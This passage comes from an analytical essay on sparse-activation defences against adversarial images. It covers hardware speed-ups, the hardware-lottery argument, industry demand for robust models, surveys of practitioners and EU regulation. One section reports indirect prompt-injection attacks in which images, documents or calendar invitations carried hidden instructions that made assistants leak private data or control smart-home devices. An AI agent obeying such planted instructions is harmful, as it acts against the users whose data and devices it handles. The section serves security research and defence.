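| *Spark Transformer* | Top-k | Text generation on low-end GPUs | 1.25 to 1.40 times |
| Cetin and colleagues | Over 99%, scattered | Whole model, batches | Up to 1.2 times |
| Lomeli and colleagues | 90%, scattered | Feed-forward block, one input at a time | 2.06 times |
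| Lomeli and colleagues, smaller gate | 90%, scattered | Feed-forward block, one input at a time | 3.31 times |

Zeros can save memory as well as time. *BitSparse* (2026) uses them to store activations compactly, which helps in training because the program has to keep every activation until it has calculated the weight updates. In Nemotron-H, a language model with eight billion weights, 92.7% of the activations in the feed-forward layers were zero, and the share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches. Using one bit per unit to mark whether it is active, and 16 bits for each active value, reduces storage from 16 bits per unit to about 2.2.

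### Would image networks run faster too?

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 timed an image network. The MobileNet result is for vision, but it concerns sparse weights. Madhyastha and colleagues mention an earlier project that used 2:4 sparsity to speed up the training of vision models, but that sparsity was also in the weights.

Methods that work on one input at a time are poorly suited to convolutional networks. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a feature map of 32 by 32 positions behaves like a batch of 1,024 inputs. The GPU could skip loading a unit's weights from memory only if the unit were inactive across the whole image. The routines for large batches are therefore more relevant, and their gains so far are about a fifth.

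Image transformers are a better match because they contain the same kind of feed-forward block as language models. In the ViT that Li and colleagues studied, 6.3% of the hidden units were active on average. Its feed-forward block has two matrices instead of three, and the GPU would have to compute the first in full, so the ideal speed-up is 2/1.063, or about 1.9 times. Cetin and colleagues also provide routines for two-matrix blocks. Nothing in their design seems to rule out images, but no one has measured the actual gain for an image classifier.

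### Chips designed for zeros

Some chips are designed for sparse activations. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons by sending a signal only when a unit fires, so inactive units require almost no work. Cerebras builds wafer-sized processors that keep weights and activations in memory beside the processing cores. The cores can wait for a non-zero value before starting a multiplication, which lets them skip zeros even when the zeros follow no pattern.

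Such chips could turn more of the ideal saving into real speed, but they wouldn't change whether a sparse network resists attacks. A GPU that multiplies the zeros computes the same class scores, apart from rounding, as a chip that skips them. An adversarial image that fools the network on one will normally fool it on the other, so researchers can test a sparse defence on ordinary GPUs.

### Did hardware steer researchers away?

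In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to large matrix multiplications, and the field advanced quickly only when researchers began to use graphics chips. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

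She also gives the example of capsule networks in computer vision, which were meant to handle rotated objects and the relations between parts better than convolutional networks do. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and similar chips. Developing a new chip for such an idea is a gamble, since it typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to generative AI, where hardware optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect other designs.

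Sparsity fits this argument only in part. Hooker herself expected hardware to catch up with scattered zeros in weights, because of wide agreement that they would be useful for compression. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence chip design by writing software for features that are not yet widely available, such as hardware for sparsity. The 2:4 support in tensor cores and the recent routines for language models are evidence for this more hopeful view.

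The move away from ReLU in language models is a clear sign that hardware did count against sparse activations. Lomeli and colleagues describe how designers replaced ReLU with smoother functions that work slightly better but produce no exact zeros. When zeros don't make a network faster, even a small gain in accuracy is reason enough to give them up. If GPUs had run faster on zeros from the start, sparse activations might have become standard, and researchers studying adversarial images would have tested them routinely.

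Hooker cautions that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But hardware is hardly an obstacle for penalties, thresholds and top-k. Unlike capsule networks, these methods run on GPUs at close to normal speed, and several groups have trained and attacked them. Slow hardware therefore can't explain why k-WTA and MeanSparse failed under better attacks.

Hardware is a much better explanation for why deep networks built on iterative sparse coding are rare. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps would multiply the 19-fold increase in compute by about eleven, to roughly 200 times the compute of ordinary training. Testing the result with a strong attack would be slow for the same reason.

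## Who would pay for a more robust vision model?

Besides hardware, the commenter in the 2021 exchange blamed the lack of profit in preventing adversarial attacks, since few people outside the research field worry about them. Surveys largely support the claim that few outsiders worry. Weak demand helps explain why companies seldom deploy any defences, but it does not explain well why so few of the defences that researchers study are sparse methods.

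### What a buyer gives up

A company that wants a robust classifier would probably start with adversarial training, and would lose accuracy on ordinary images. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Let p be the share of images that an attacker has altered, and suppose an error on one of those costs k times as much as an ordinary error. The buyer breaks even when

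(1 − p) · clean accuracy lost = p · k · accuracy gained under attack

The table applies this rule to the ResNet-18 trained by Xiao and colleagues and the ResNet50 tested by Dapello and colleagues. The ImageNet attacks were weak, so the ResNet50 figures are only a rough guide.

| Network | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy gained under attack | Break-even share of attacked images, k = 1 | Break-even share, k = 100 |
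|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points | 18% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 13.2 points | 35.9 points | 27% | 0.4% |

If all errors were equally harmful, more than a quarter of the ImageNet pictures would have to be adversarial for the robust network to make fewer errors overall. An app that sorts holiday photographs will never receive that many. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, about one attacked picture in 270 is enough, a rate that is more plausible for a system that guards money or restricted areas.

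Newer robust networks lose less accuracy, partly because they are much larger. WideResNet-82-12, for example, has a clean accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10, but it needs about 47 times as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-18. Ten-step adversarial training multiplies that by about eleven, so one pass through the training data would take roughly 500 times as much computation as ordinary training of a ResNet-18. The buyer also pays for the larger network's extra computation on every image it classifies. On ImageNet, which remains harder, even the network MeanSparse started from misclassified about two in five images under AutoAttack.

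Other defences also reduce accuracy on clean images. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures. The research group FAR.AI reports in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that DiffPure's ImageNet accuracy is 74% on clean images and 43% under attack at 4/255. On a collection of celebrity portraits, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 99.43% to 94%, which means about ten times as many errors.

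### What practitioners say

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity firms. All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to attacks on machine learning. One security analyst, more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails, said such attacks looked "futuristic".

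The interviewers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.) The sample may understate concern about vision, because the organisations didn't make physical products such as cars or drones.

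Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against adversarial attacks, so some of the weak demand comes from the mistaken belief that someone else has dealt with the problem.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey, asked 139 practitioners about actual incidents. Twenty-four said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of those five involved altered inputs. In one, job applicants used spam to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

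Practitioners who dismissed altered inputs as a threat usually said that an attacker couldn't reach the data (11 replies), that the attack didn't fit their use (10) or that nobody would have a motive (7). The 15 respondents from IT security firms were more concerned. Organisations that had already experienced an attack or expected one tended to have more defences, as we would expect if buyers were weighing the cost of a defence against the likely damage.

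In the newest survey of practitioners, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. The sample is too small to reveal a trend, but respondents with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks, while those with a background in machine learning did not. The people who train the networks may therefore be less likely to ask for a defence than the people who protect the company's computers.

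Many companies don't train their own networks. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) covered 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Among those using computer vision or image generation, 60% had bought external software or a ready-made system. Of all the businesses surveyed, 39% said they didn't expect AI suppliers to build in particular security features, and 33% were unsure. The sample doesn't represent British business as a whole, but it suggests that a supplier who gave up accuracy on clean images for robustness would often be selling something the customer hadn't asked for.

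### Attackers have cheaper methods

A small perturbation budget makes sense for attackers who need the altered image to look unchanged, but many don't need that. A spammer's image can have an odd border, a strange font or a tilted logo, as long as people can read the message. A misleading word written inside a picture can fool CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, and adding one requires no programming.

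In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for criminals who use the methods in the research literature. They found no case involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and when the researchers examined some of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

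Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. By comparison, the averaging attack that broke k-WTA evaluates the network about two million times for a single image.

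Real systems also have more than one defence. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block mass attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few items reach. Suppose three independent layers each let through 20% of the spam, so that 0.8% passes all three. An attack that completely defeats one layer raises this to 4%, five times as much, but the other two layers still stop 96%.

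Most attackers can't use white-box methods. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model. The table compares the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

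| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | none listed |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

Most published attacks need more queries than the stricter systems allow. A company can block many of them by limiting queries, which costs far less than retraining a network and doesn't affect accuracy on clean images. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also argues for changing the system's design, after reviewing incidents that others had presented as real-world attacks. Academics had carried out some of these attacks without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to.

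Deliberate evasion is nevertheless common where someone gains from it. One practitioner in the 2022 survey had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then share the results. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, one interviewee described criminals who exploited gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, probably without knowing that a research field studied such attacks. For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. People can also evade image filters and face recognition without computing a gradient, by cropping or mirroring a banned picture or holding someone else's photograph up to a camera.

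Some attacks may be missing from the public record. A successful adversarial image looks normal, so its victim may record it as an ordinary error, and companies have reasons to keep attacks secret. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their finding that no one had concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. That paper concerns computer networks, but there seems to be no confirmed criminal case on the public record for images either.

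### Images aimed at assistants and agents

Most of these surveys predate the wide use of assistants that interpret images and agents that operate a computer from screenshots. A stranger can show an agent an image through a web page, an email or a shared document. A successful attack might make the agent send a file or change a setting, which is usually worth more to the attacker than a wrong label.

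The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will process. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists several examples. In a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference, a poisoned document made ChatGPT leak private data. A malicious calendar invitation gave an attacker control of smart-home devices through Google's Gemini. Neither attack depended on altered pixels, but the paper also cites work by Lee showing that instructions inside an image can get past text-only filters.

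Researchers have attacked agents with images as well. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences, cites a study of malicious image patches aimed at agents that operate a computer. By March 2026, indirect prompt injection was the subject of a large public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Attacks through images are clearly possible, but nobody seems to have published a count of criminal ones, so their frequency is unknown.

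This threat could create customers for robust vision models, but such models would solve only part of the problem. A network that resisted every pixel change of up to 8/255 would still read the hidden instructions, perhaps more reliably than before, because legible text is not a small perturbation. The harm comes from obeying those instructions. Robustness matters more when an attacker has optimised the pixels of a patch, although an attacker who controls the whole patch may not need to keep the changes small. The main tests of sparse vision defences measure errors in classifying images, so a buyer can learn little from them about how an agent would perform under attack.

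### A legal duty with a later deadline

The law can create demand for robust models even when customers don't ask for them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used for biometric identification and as safety components in products, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must include technical measures against inputs designed to make the model err, and the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues (2023) call the words "where appropriate" crucial because systems give outsiders such different levels of access.

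The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It also covers detecting and responding to attacks, so a company might comply through monitoring and restricted access without making the network itself more robust.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses that the AI Act itself lists, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 15 therefore can't yet have had its full effect on demand.

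Regulation seems to influence buyers of AI security in general. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) draws on a survey of 50 firms that sell AI security services. Over half said clients came to them partly to meet regulatory requirements. Legislation would encourage 51% to offer more services, and 70% wanted greater demand from clients. About half said that clients who thought their existing security was sufficient, or who underestimated the risk of a breach, showed little interest.

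Even so, the market is growing. Studies for the department counted 66 AI security providers in Britain in 2025 and 111 in 2026. Their most common service is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's system. A client can buy this without losing any accuracy on unaltered images, and it covers much more than small changes to images.

### Demand for robustness and demand for sparsity

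The commenter's argument combines companies' demand for robust models with researchers' demand for particular defences. If few companies want robust vision models, all defences, including adversarial training, should be rare in commercial products. But low commercial demand doesn't explain why a researcher who has already decided to study defences would choose adversarial training over sparse activations.

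Researchers have worked on adversarial robustness without waiting for customers. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. In 2023, FAR.AI wrote that the robustness field had received a lot of attention but made only modest progress. With so much research under way, people would have developed a promising sparse defence even if no company wanted to buy it.

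Companies also want sparsity for reasons other than robustness. Sakana AI and Nvidia have worked on sparse activations to make language models faster and cheaper to run. A defence that also saved computation would be easier to sell than adversarial training, which adds to the cost. However, the savings on GPUs are recent and still small, so this advantage could hardly have helped sparse defences before 2021.

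Poor results are a better explanation than the lack of money that the commenter blamed in December 2021. By then, stronger attacks had already reduced the accuracy of random pruning and k-WTA to almost zero. MeanSparse later topped a public leaderboard until an adaptive attack removed its gain. Its brief success suggests that researchers will notice a sparse method that seems to work.

A defence that fails against an expert might still be useful to a customer with modest needs. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences effective only against attackers with limited knowledge have value, because such attackers are more common. k-WTA doesn't meet even this lower standard because it also failed against black-box attackers, though the averaging attack on it poses little threat to a company that allows only 100 queries. Random pruning also has a practical problem, because it averages 100 runs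 for each image and about 36% of the practitioners in the 2023 survey needed results in real time.

A plain L1 penalty on activations still hasn't had a strong test, so poor results don't fully explain why researchers have neglected sparse activations. A paying customer might have prompted someone to run that test, but a university group with a few GPUs could have run it anyway. Researchers may have decided it wasn't worth their time because related designs had failed.
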